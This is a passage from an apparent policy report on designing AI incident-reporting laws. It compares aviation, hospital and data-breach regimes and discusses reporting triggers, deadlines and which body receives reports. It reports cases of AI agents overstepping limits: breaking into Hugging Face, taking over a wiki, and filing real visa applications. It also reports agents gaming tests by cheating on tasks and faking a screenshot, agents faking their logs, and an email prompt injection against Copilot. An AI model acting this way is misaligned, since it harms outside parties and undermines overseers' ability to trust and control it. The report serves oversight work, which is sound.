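By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but according to the newsletter, no one can know how many crashes it has prevented. The totals also don't measure how safe flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had returned to 106,087 by 2023.

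Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. NASA also runs a confidential system on the same model for reporting close calls on trains, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined it. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their staff also have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

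The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names from reports, which protects a pilot because there are many thousands of others. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about thousands of agents taking over a wiki would point to its source even with every name removed. The FAA's promise not to punish pilots who report is valuable only because it could otherwise fine them or suspend their licenses. AI engineers have no license to lose, and their companies often face no penalty for the event itself. A voluntary system modeled on ASRS would therefore have little to offer them unless the government had binding rules whose penalties it could waive.

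### Hospitals: compulsory and mostly ignored

Data from American hospitals show how badly a compulsory system can fail. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services identified cases of patient harm, then checked whether hospitals had reported them. In the 25 states and the District of Columbia that had reporting systems at the time, inspectors found 35 events that hospitals were required to report. The hospitals had reported three of them (O'Reilly, 2012, *Most hospital adverse events not reported to state systems*).

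Narrow rules reduced the total further. According to HealthExec's *OIG: Adverse events widespread, but hospitals fail to report*, only about 12% of the harm events met a state's requirements for reporting, and hospitals reported about 1% of all the events to a state. The sample of 35 is small, but the shortfall is large enough that the exact figure hardly matters.

The main cause seems to have been ignorance more than concealment, since hospital officials did not know about most of the unreported events because their own incident systems had missed them. The inspectors later reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the harm events, compared with 86% in the 2012 findings, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review). That may be a real improvement, although nothing shows that compulsory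 reporting caused it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that staff often did not regard events as harm because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

Voluntary reporting does no better in medicine. *Viewpoint: Patient safety in primary care* cites a study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events. The article also describes 113 Swedish malpractice claims involving death or serious injury. Medical officers had reported only 20% of these to the national authority. Switching between voluntary and compulsory reporting would not have solved the hospitals' problem, because people cannot report events they have not noticed.

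Like hospitals, AI developers can fail to notice incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a week before OpenAI knew about it, and on-call staff had earlier seen warning signs without recognizing their importance. Software can search an agent's logs far faster than a nurse can review patients' charts, but agents can fake their logs. The hospital inspectors counted incidents independently and compared their count with the reports, and nobody outside the AI companies has yet done the same for AI. Without that check, a state that receives no reports cannot tell whether any incidents went undetected.

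### Data breaches: compulsory and modestly effective

Every US state now requires companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They compared changes within each state over time, allowing for national trends and factors such as income and unemployment. A working version of the study put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An earlier version, with data only to 2007, found a reduction of 2%, according to Schneier in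 *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Disclosure laws therefore probably reduce identity theft, but the effect is small and its size is uncertain.

A breach law may make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to complain about it. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers from each state, and their result held.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) is more useful to someone drafting a law because it estimates the effects of separate provisions. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the two had closely matching rates of identity theft complaints before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference that emerged between the two rates after adoption.

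| Provision | Change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% |
| Duty to disclose the theft of encrypted data along with its key | −11.46% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.91% |

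Notifying a regulator is associated with a larger reduction than notifying only the people affected, which is encouraging for laws that require AI companies to report to the government. Kesari cautions that his method cannot isolate the mechanism. States also tend to adopt several provisions, so adding the percentages together would be wrong.

Romanosky and colleagues found no extra benefit from stricter laws, which seems to conflict with these results, but their measure of strictness did not include notifying a regulator. They counted a law as strict if it had a low trigger for disclosure, covered every kind of organization and let individuals sue. The two studies at least agree that lowering the trigger, which forces companies to disclose more breaches, did not help. It is hard to see why more notices would lead to the 4.91% increase in theft that Kesari found, so one should be careful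 about basing policy on it.

Breach laws resemble the AI reporting laws more than ASRS does, because they also require companies to report their own failures. The main difference is that breach laws warn the people affected, who can then freeze their credit before a thief opens an account in their name. The American AI laws send confidential reports to officials, and the people at risk may never hear of them. Every state that required notice to a regulator also required notice to the people affected, so we cannot use Kesari's figures to estimate what confidential reporting would achieve alone.

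### Arguments for compulsion

Supporters of a duty to report usually begin with the fact that companies know more than governments about what their models have done. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Arnold and Llerena also support a wider duty.

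OpenAI disclosed the breach without any law clearly requiring it to, which opponents can cite in reply. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence would have been risky. The German wiki is a better test, because no victim was raising the alarm and OpenAI kept quiet until outsiders exposed the episode. It is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is unreliable when a company could keep an incident quiet, although a compulsory system with a high threshold would not have required a report either.

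A second argument for compulsory reporting is that a company looks like the most dangerous developer if it describes its failures and its rivals do not. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage.

It is less clear that customers punish companies for bad news. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only where a Lowe's was nearby, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

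The study is weaker than its title suggests. Its margin of error on sales allows for a loss of around 15%, though store visits were measured more precisely and are unlikely to have fallen by more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Banks choosing an AI supplier may also be less forgiving than the stores' customers.

The case for voluntary reporting is also weaker if customers ignore news of breaches. Lenard and Rubin, critics of breach laws whom Romanosky and colleagues discuss, argued that companies would notify customers voluntarily if customers valued it enough, because the market would reward companies that did. But customers who don't react to a breach are unlikely to reward a company for announcing one.

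The third argument for compulsion is that regulators need complete data to learn from incidents. A regulator that hears only from willing companies cannot tell whether a type of failure is common or one developer is just more open. The voluntary scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed would reward companies for contributing, but with so few frontier developers, one refusal would still leave a large gap in the data. However, the hospital figures show that compulsion does not make data complete either. It gives the authority a right to the information, but that right is useful only if the company has the information.

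### Arguments against compulsion

The most serious objection, which Kolt and colleagues also raised, is that legal risk discourages companies from looking for problems. Wei and Heim point to companies that deliberately keep fewer records for fear that incident reports will appear in lawsuits. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a study of Japanese hospitals, describes a similar contrast. Staff widely report near misses and other events inside the hospital, where most cases are minor and carry little risk of litigation, while the compulsory national system deals only with deaths, which carry a high risk.

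Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to look for incidents. OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 53 the year before, proposed this on August 21, 2026, when it asked the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor new models in training or evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

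A duty to monitor would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. It would not lower the threshold for reporting, so a developer might be required to detect a break-in but not to tell the state about it. Legislators who take up OpenAI's idea would need to change both the monitoring rules and the reporting threshold.

Some critics expect compulsory reports to be cosmetic. Hydari and colleagues suspect that breach laws may be ineffective because the loss of sales meant to motivate companies does not happen. When federal rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects American carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave regulators confusing answers. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems it had said were not safety issues, according to Wei and Heim.

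This objection applies more to vague rules than to compulsion. Some breach laws exempted encrypted data without covering cases where a thief also took the key. Kesari found the largest reduction in identity theft complaints in states that closed this loophole. An empty report is also less useful to the company that files it if the regulator can ask follow-up questions, as the EU's AI Office can.

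Burden and duplication are problems in neighboring fields. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents in the United States, spread over 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. The Frontier Model Forum also lists large numbers of minor reports among the drawbacks of broad mandates. Governments can reduce duplication by giving companies one place to report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for events such as oil spills and railroad accidents, passing each report to the right agency. The three state AI laws share a definition but have no common reporting office.

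Reports may also expose secrets to attackers or competitors. Confidentiality rules can limit this risk, but the public then learns less. A voluntary system has the same problem, since details are no safer when a company chooses to send them.

The last objection is that large companies gain from rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the leading labs wanted complicated safety rules for this reason, and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. In 2025, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules, writing to Governor Newsom that "Large firms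 can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

The worry about burdening small companies applies more to a duty to monitor than to a duty to report. OpenAI says its new safeguards for training and evaluation have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and such costs would be harder for a start-up to bear. Filling in California's short reporting form costs almost nothing by comparison. The training threshold also exempts most small companies, because few can afford a training run large enough to meet it.

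The arguments favor requiring companies to report serious incidents and to monitor for them, since companies have the most reason to keep quiet about those events. The case for compulsion is much weaker for minor near misses, which are numerous and for which frank detail matters more than a complete count. A voluntary channel with protection from penalties is worth trying for these, though the railroads' experience suggests that companies may not take part.

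### What public incident databases can replace

A legislator might question whether companies need to report AI failures at all when journalists and the public already record them. Wei and Heim name three leading collections run by private groups: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Each accepts submissions from anyone, filters them and publishes the results. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor instead searches the web for news reports and classifies what it finds.

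Unlike confidential reports to a government, these collections are public and name the companies involved. Researchers have used them to develop categories of AI failure. They also record incidents that fall below every legal threshold or involve companies the laws do not cover. A regulator can use them to check on developers by asking why a company did not report an injury that appears in the news.

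But incident databases can only record what has become public. In the earlier example of the agent that switched off a hospital alarm, a local newspaper might report the patient's death and name the product, and a volunteer might add the case to a database. The volunteer would not know whether the developer had seen the same behavior in testing, what instructions the agent had received or which safeguard had failed. If the agent had done this in a closed test, there would be no entry. The six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026 all involved unreleased models or training runs, so outsiders had little chance of finding them first.

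Totals from these databases are also poor evidence of how often AI fails. A rise may reflect more incidents, wider use of AI or greater interest among editors. News outlets are more likely to report a strange reply from a famous chatbot than a less visible error in a warehouse.

Asking the public to report directly to the government would supply only part of the missing information. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Companies' complaint systems therefore probably contain much of what users know about AI failures.

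The databases could be more useful if companies and governments contributed to them. Wei and Heim give the example of a directory of American dam failures and other incidents, which combines material from federal programs, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. AI has nothing comparable yet, and most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. California's annual summary will not help much, because officials will remove the details that would let an editor match a report to a known case.

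## Choosing what must be reported, how soon and in what detail

A mandatory reporting law has to define which events must be reported. Wei and Heim describe several ways to do this, such as listing the events or setting tests based on outcomes, system behavior or broken procedures. They could not say which approach suits AI, so drafters have to reason from cases.

Whether a company must report an incident that caused no apparent harm depends on the reporting trigger the drafter chooses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such incident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. The department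 processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems.

### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Injuries and damage, including those from ordinary errors | The warnings that came before the harm | Few reports if the harm must be serious, but proving the cause can be slow |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Theft, before the thief has used the model | Anything the model does by itself | Few reports, all of them highly sensitive |
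| Specified behavior by the model | Escapes, deception and intrusions that hurt nobody | Behavior the drafter did not foresee, and misuse of an obedient model | Possibly thousands of reports, and disputes over words such as "deceive" |
| A dangerous capability | A model's ability to help build a weapon, before anyone uses it | Failures of models with no unusual abilities | A reason for companies to test less |
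| A failed safeguard | Weak filters, monitors and test environments | Harm that no safeguard was meant to prevent | Many trivial reports, unless the law names the safeguards |
| A near miss | Harm that luck or a control prevented | Weaknesses that have not yet caused an event | A large volume, and guesswork about what might have happened |

Unauthorized access to model weights is probably the easiest reporting trigger to defend, because security staff can often establish whether it happened and nobody can take back a stolen copy. Arnold and Llerena would make both model theft and loss of control reportable even if no harm follows.

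Reportable behavior is harder to define. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the evaluation organization METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A law that required a report every time a model deceived its testers would send the receiving office a large number of cases like this. A narrower law would require a report only when a model acts on an outside system without authorization, which would cover the visa applications but not the fake screenshot.

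A dangerous capability can improve gradually over months of training rather than appear in a single event, so two companies with the same test results might disagree about whether they had discovered one. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would nevertheless require developers to report such capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The duty would be clearer if the law tied it to a score on a named test and required companies to run that test.

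A safeguard failure can be serious even if only testers have exploited it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to give up sensitive information without the user's knowledge. But people also get past chatbot filters in trivial ways. A drafter could limit this trigger to the safeguards a company relies on in its published safety framework, since their failure undermines what the company has told the public.

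### Where three think tanks would draw the line

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, favors a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Dixon and Frase (2025) worked out the mandatory part for CSET in *AI Incidents*. They would require reports of both harmful incidents and near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other car is at the intersection. Reporting hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, would be voluntary.

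Dixon and Frase argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome and can also show what prevented the harm. This is persuasive for AI agents, because the outcome often depends on luck. If the visa forms had been complete, officials might have processed them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, also recommends making near misses reportable, but the Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing.

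Dixon and Frase also worry about volume, warning that reports of general risks and issues could overwhelm the system. But their own scope is very wide, covering any AI system and counting damage to reputations and mental health as harm. They leave designing a severity scale to later work, and without one an authority could receive reports of near misses of every size. They expect regulators to refine the scope after collecting data, so the first years would be expensive.

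The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, approached the problem in 2024 by asking what the UK government would fail to see. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, identified these gaps:

- failures of highly capable models, including misaligned agents;
- errors in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits;
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons;
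- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply.

He recommended that the government begin by reporting incidents in its own public services. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. Starting with the government would cost little and require no new duty on companies, and officials would find the faults in the reporting form before requiring anyone else to use it. But they would learn little from mistakes in benefit decisions about how a frontier model behaves in a closed test. The proposal identifies where to look for incidents but leaves the reporting threshold to be decided later.

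Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, think reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also think a law can cover many kinds of event if it asks for only a few sentences, but should cover fewer if it demands a long technical disclosure.

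This principle is good guidance for drafting the law but would be a poor legal test. A compliance officer cannot know what would surprise the government, and a company that wanted to stay quiet could say the event had not surprised it. Drafters should use the principle to choose concrete triggers, then put only those triggers in the law. The principle also gives them a reason to drop a trigger once the failure it covers is well understood, because further reports would not change anyone's mind.

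### Tests that need facts nobody has yet

Some existing tests, such as the deception test in California's definition, depend on conclusions that a company can reach only by investigating. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehavior by AI agents, found that nearly every incident it examined appeared to fall outside that definition, though it did not analyze each case legally.

Reporting triggers would be better based on facts that the engineer on call can see, such as an agent logging in to a server without authorization, someone copying the weights, or staff having to cut off a model that did not stop when ordered to. The engineer does not need to know whether the model "intended" to deceive anyone. Questions about motive, cause and future risk can wait for a later report.

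*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers define which events count as incidents in a preparatory phase, before any occur. It draws on American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and biological research that others could misuse. Definitions written for a particular model can be more precise than a statute, but the company has an interest in writing them narrowly. They could also miss events nobody anticipated. Few people planning a test would have listed a visa application among the things to watch for, so the law also needs a general reporting trigger.

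Companies also learn about incidents late and from unexpected sources. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four, and that its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The duty to report should therefore begin whenever a company receives credible information about an incident, including from a customer's complaint, and should cover old incidents found in a new search.

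### An illustration with 80 invented events

Suppose frontier developers have 80 safety events in a year. One causes serious harm, 14 cause minor harm and 65 cause none, roughly the proportions in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite. The other numbers are made up. Twelve of the events are warnings, meaning that a proper investigation would uncover a problem that could later cause a disaster, but nobody knows at the time which twelve they are.

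| Kind of event | Events | Warnings among them |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm after a model got past its limits | 1 | 1 |
| Minor harm after a model got past its limits | 3 | 2 |
| Minor harm from an ordinary error | 11 | 0 |
| No harm, although a model got past its limits | 9 | 6 |
| No harm, because a control blocked the model | 22 | 2 |
| No harm, although someone copied weights or a key safeguard failed | 4 | 1 |
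| No harm from an ordinary error | 30 | 0 |

A harm test requires a report whenever anyone suffers even slight harm, while a behavior test requires one whenever a model gets past its limits or tries to.

Under a two-tier test, developers must file a full report if serious harm occurs, a model gets past its limits, weights are copied, or a key safeguard fails. Blocked attempts and minor harm from ordinary errors each need only one line in a quarterly log, and harmless errors need not be reported. A government reviewer spends ten hours on each full report and half an hour on each line of the log.

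| | Harm test | Behavior test | Two-tier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 15 | 35 | 17 |
| Log lines | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Warnings missed | 9 | 1 | 0, but 2 appear only in the log |
| Reviewer hours | 150 | 350 | 186.5 |

The harm test takes the least work but leaves three-quarters of the warnings unreported. If it covered only serious harm, as the American laws mostly do, it would produce a single report and leave eleven warnings unreported. The behavior test captures nearly all of the warnings but takes more than twice as much work, and most of its reports concern attempts that a control had already stopped.

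The two-tier test does well partly because it includes stolen weights and failed safeguards. Adding both to the behavior test would catch the last warning and bring the total to 390 hours. The rest of the saving comes from the log, and it would disappear only if reviewers needed about five and a half hours per line. But a tired reviewer may skim the log and miss the two warnings in it. The result also depends on companies sorting events honestly. A developer that recorded an escape as a blocked attempt would reduce a full report to a single line, so officials would need to check a sample of the log against the company's records.

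The result depends heavily on the number of blocked attempts. With 2,200 instead of 22, the behavior test would take 22,130 hours, or about eleven full-time reviewers, and the two-tier test about 1,276 hours. Letting companies group similar attempts would reduce both numbers. Sidhu and colleagues list counting as an unsolved problem, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people or deployments. EU financial rules combine related computer incidents that share a root cause when judging whether they are serious enough to report, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). An AI law could do the same, so that forty small failures with one cause would produce one full report instead of forty one-line entries that nobody connects.

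### Models still inside the company

A reporting threshold that applies only after a model's release would miss many of the most informative events. Arnold and Llerena warn that the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. GovAI recommends that reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use.

Incident reports show only what has gone wrong, so officials also need regular reports to learn how a company uses its unreleased models from day to day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favors a fixed schedule over updates that accompany a product release, because the risks of internal use can arise at any time. Arnold and Llerena note that METR has argued that periodic reporting also removes a reason to rush an assessment before a launch.

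*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that the detail in each report depend on how much capability or risk has increased since the last one. A large increase would call for intensive testing, while a model no riskier than one the company has already assessed and released might qualify for a lighter report. Information about insider threats would go in a confidential annex, kept separate from accounts of misbehavior by the AI. The weakness of this scheme is that the company measures the increase itself, so the law should also set a minimum standard for the assessments.

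### Changing the scope later

Any list of triggers will go out of date. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Incident reports can provide some of the missing evidence, but only if the first reporting threshold is low enough for developers to file some.

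Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow power to revise the reporting rules. The agency could add a trigger after a surprising event, drop one that is no longer useful, and publish examples for compliance officers. Without this power, each change needs a new statute. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California was considering changes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes expanded incident reporting among its recommendations.

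An agency that can widen the reporting rules can also narrow them, and the companies that file reports will lobby it to do so. A legislature can limit this risk by listing in the statute a few incidents that companies must always report, such as stolen model weights and unauthorized access to outside systems, and letting the agency add to the list but not remove anything from it.

### How soon

A report filed within a day can bring help or protect other victims, but parts of it will be wrong. Waiting two months can let a company explain what happened, but by then it is too late to prevent any of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause. Such deadlines lead to unreliable reports or impose demands that companies cannot meet.

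The usual approach is to ask for a short notice first and a full report later. Wei and Heim suggest this for severe AI incidents because the notice lets the government decide whether to respond while the company investigates. The EU's Code of Practice already does this. The three American states let companies amend a report but do not require a fuller one, so a company can comply by filing a single four-sentence report.

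Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reporting for a few very severe incidents. They think events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a slower timetable, so that engineers can concentrate on the repair. That may be right for the full report, but OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on other companies' services. Those companies needed to know quickly, and spending half an hour writing a notice would hardly have delayed the repair.

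Arnold and Llerena suggest that the full report could follow once the company has resolved the event, or sooner if officials ask. Since the company largely decides when an event is resolved, the law should also set a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the notice, with extensions for companies that explain what they are still investigating. It should protect companies from penalties for honest mistakes in the first notice, because otherwise lawyers will delay the notice until they have checked every word.

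### The questions a useful report answers

The first notice should contain only what someone needs in order to act:

- What happened, when did it start, and is it still going on?
- Which model was involved, and has the developer stopped it?
- Who else may be at risk, and has the developer told them?
- Does the developer need help, and whom can officials call?

The full report has to let a reader judge how worrying the event was. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face breach, drawing some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. Most would apply to any incident involving an AI agent:

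- How hard was it for the model to get past its limits, and had the developer secured the environment properly?
- What instructions and incentives did the model have? Behavior that appears only under strong pressure may be less likely in ordinary use.
- How did its safeguards and tools differ from those of the public version?
- How did the developer detect the event, and how long had it been going on?
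- How much time and effort did it take to stop?
- Had the developer seen anything similar before?
- How quickly did it tell the victims and the police?
- When will it use the model again, and what will it change first?
- What does it still not know?

Dixon and Frase's template is better suited to harm from products already in use. Its questions cover the type of harm, how many people it affected, how long it lasted and whether it is reversible. They also cover whether the people affected could challenge the AI's output or opt out, which matters for a hiring tool but hardly at all for a runaway test agent. Developers would attach a model card, which describes a model's intended use and test results, and a datasheet on its training data. An authority could use one short set of common questions and add the agent or product questions as needed.

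Dixon and Frase would let regulators mix multiple-choice fields, rating scales and free text. Officials can add up the multiple-choice answers and ratings across companies. Free text matters more for unfamiliar events, because a list of options written in advance would not have included a model applying for visas.

These answers will be unreliable if the company has not kept records. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the American state laws require a report but do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data to keep. For an agent, that would presumably include its instructions, its messages, the commands it ran, its permissions and the exact version of the model. The duty to keep these records has to apply before anything goes wrong, as it does under the EU Code.

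## Choosing who receives reports and what happens to them

A detailed report is of little use if nobody in the receiving office can interpret it or act on it. The laws in force send reports to an emergency-management office in California, a financial regulator in New York, an emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois, and the AI Office in the EU. Whoever drafts the next law will have to weigh a recipient's technical skill, its legal power and how frank companies would be with it, and no single body is likely to offer all three.

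### Five possible recipients

| Recipient | Expertise | Staffing | Power to compel evidence | Conflict with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-management office | Urgent response and coordination | Large, but with few AI specialists | None in California's reporting section | Low, unless prosecutors also get the report |
| Financial or consumer regulator | Supervising companies and writing rules | New York's AI office is only starting to hire | Usually strong | High |
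| Technical institute | Testing and understanding models | Specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire | Usually none | Low |
| Cybersecurity agency | Intrusions, software flaws and warnings | Existing teams for cyber incidents | Depends on the cyber law involved | Usually low |
| Independent investigation board | Finding causes | Would need to recruit AI investigators | Strong, if modeled on aviation | Low, because it cannot punish |

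An emergency-management office is used to taking urgent calls and coordinating agencies, so it is suited to handling incidents that are still causing harm. California's office, Cal OES, also has some cybersecurity expertise. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page hosts the portal for AI reports, and the Governor of California (2026) has expanded that center's role as the state's hub for information on cyber threats.

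The size of Cal OES does not show how many of its staff work on AI. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office, but $2.4 billion of the money was for special programs and grants, including disaster funding (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The clearest evidence of AI expertise is a single appointment. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) describes how the California Council on Science and Technology placed Michael Chen, formerly of METR, at Cal OES in June 2026. His brief includes critical safety incidents and sabotage by AI agents. One adviser can explain a technical report to senior officials, but he cannot be on call every night or investigate several incidents at once.

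New York originally planned to give its Attorney General a leading role. Under the final law, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can also write rules and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, will enforce some of the act's provisions. It can therefore quickly turn lessons from the reports into requirements, but companies know that the office they report to may later penalize them. The office made its first full-time hire in September, less than four months before reports become compulsory.

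Consumer regulators can demand evidence without an AI reporting law. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* describes how Alabama used consumer-protection law to subpoena OpenAI in August, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, which, if true, shows that legal power is not enough by itself. Officials also need to know which logs exist and how to tell when some are missing.

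A technical institute is better placed to judge whether an agent's escape shows a new ability or only a badly built test environment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is one such institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. Developers may speak more freely to people who cannot fine them, but they can also refuse to answer.

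A cybersecurity agency knows how to warn people about a software flaw and get it repaired, but it may be less prepared to deal with a model's behavior. Wei and Heim note that engineers can often patch a security flaw, while AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. In the Hugging Face breach, a cybersecurity agency could have dealt with the stolen credentials, but it would probably have needed help to explain why the agents went looking for the test answers.

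Since the strengths are spread across different bodies, the most practical arrangement is probably a single place to file reports, with a legal duty to pass each one to the people who can use it. An emergency office could receive the report, a technical institute could interpret the evidence, and a regulator could handle any breach of the rules.

### An independent investigation board

None of those bodies exists mainly to find out why something went wrong. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does that job. It has no regulatory authority over the companies it investigates, but it can issue subpoenas, and it lets outside experts and affected companies take part in its inquiries. Wei and Heim argue that taking part makes companies more willing to cooperate, because it gives them access to information about the incident.

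A similar board for AI could have set the terms of the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. It could have included the question of how well OpenAI responded, which the company's outside investigators agreed not to examine. Such a board could also examine a regulator's mistakes.

The NTSB's weakness is that it can only make recommendations. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and judged the agency's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. One disputed recommendation would require a system that the board's chair said could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. A law creating an AI board should therefore require regulators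 and developers to answer the board's recommendations publicly and give reasons for any refusal.

Independent boards can also run short of members. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the five-member NTSB would be down to three members unless someone new took a seat by early October.

An AI board would also start without agreed methods for investigating or classifying incidents, whereas aviation investigators can draw on decades of practice with wreckage and flight recorders. It would make sense to begin with a small unit that has guaranteed independence and investigates a few serious cases a year, and to build a full board if the caseload justifies one.

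Private auditors could supply some of the staff, and Arnold and Llerena think such auditors would be well placed to gather facts after an incident. Two recent California laws could help. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor that approved a model's safeguards should not investigate their failure.

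### What should happen after a report arrives

Suppose a developer reports on a Friday evening that an agent under test has escaped through an unknown flaw in a widely used software package and logged in to a medical supplier's server.

**Triage.** Someone has to read the report the night it arrives and find out whether the agent has stopped and who else is exposed. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but the reporting section that Counsel Stack reproduces sets no deadline for that review, so a report that satisfies the law could go unread over a weekend.

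It helps to sort reports by what officials need to do next. An escape that is still under way needs a phone call, even if it has done little damage, while a worse incident that ended a month ago can wait until working hours.

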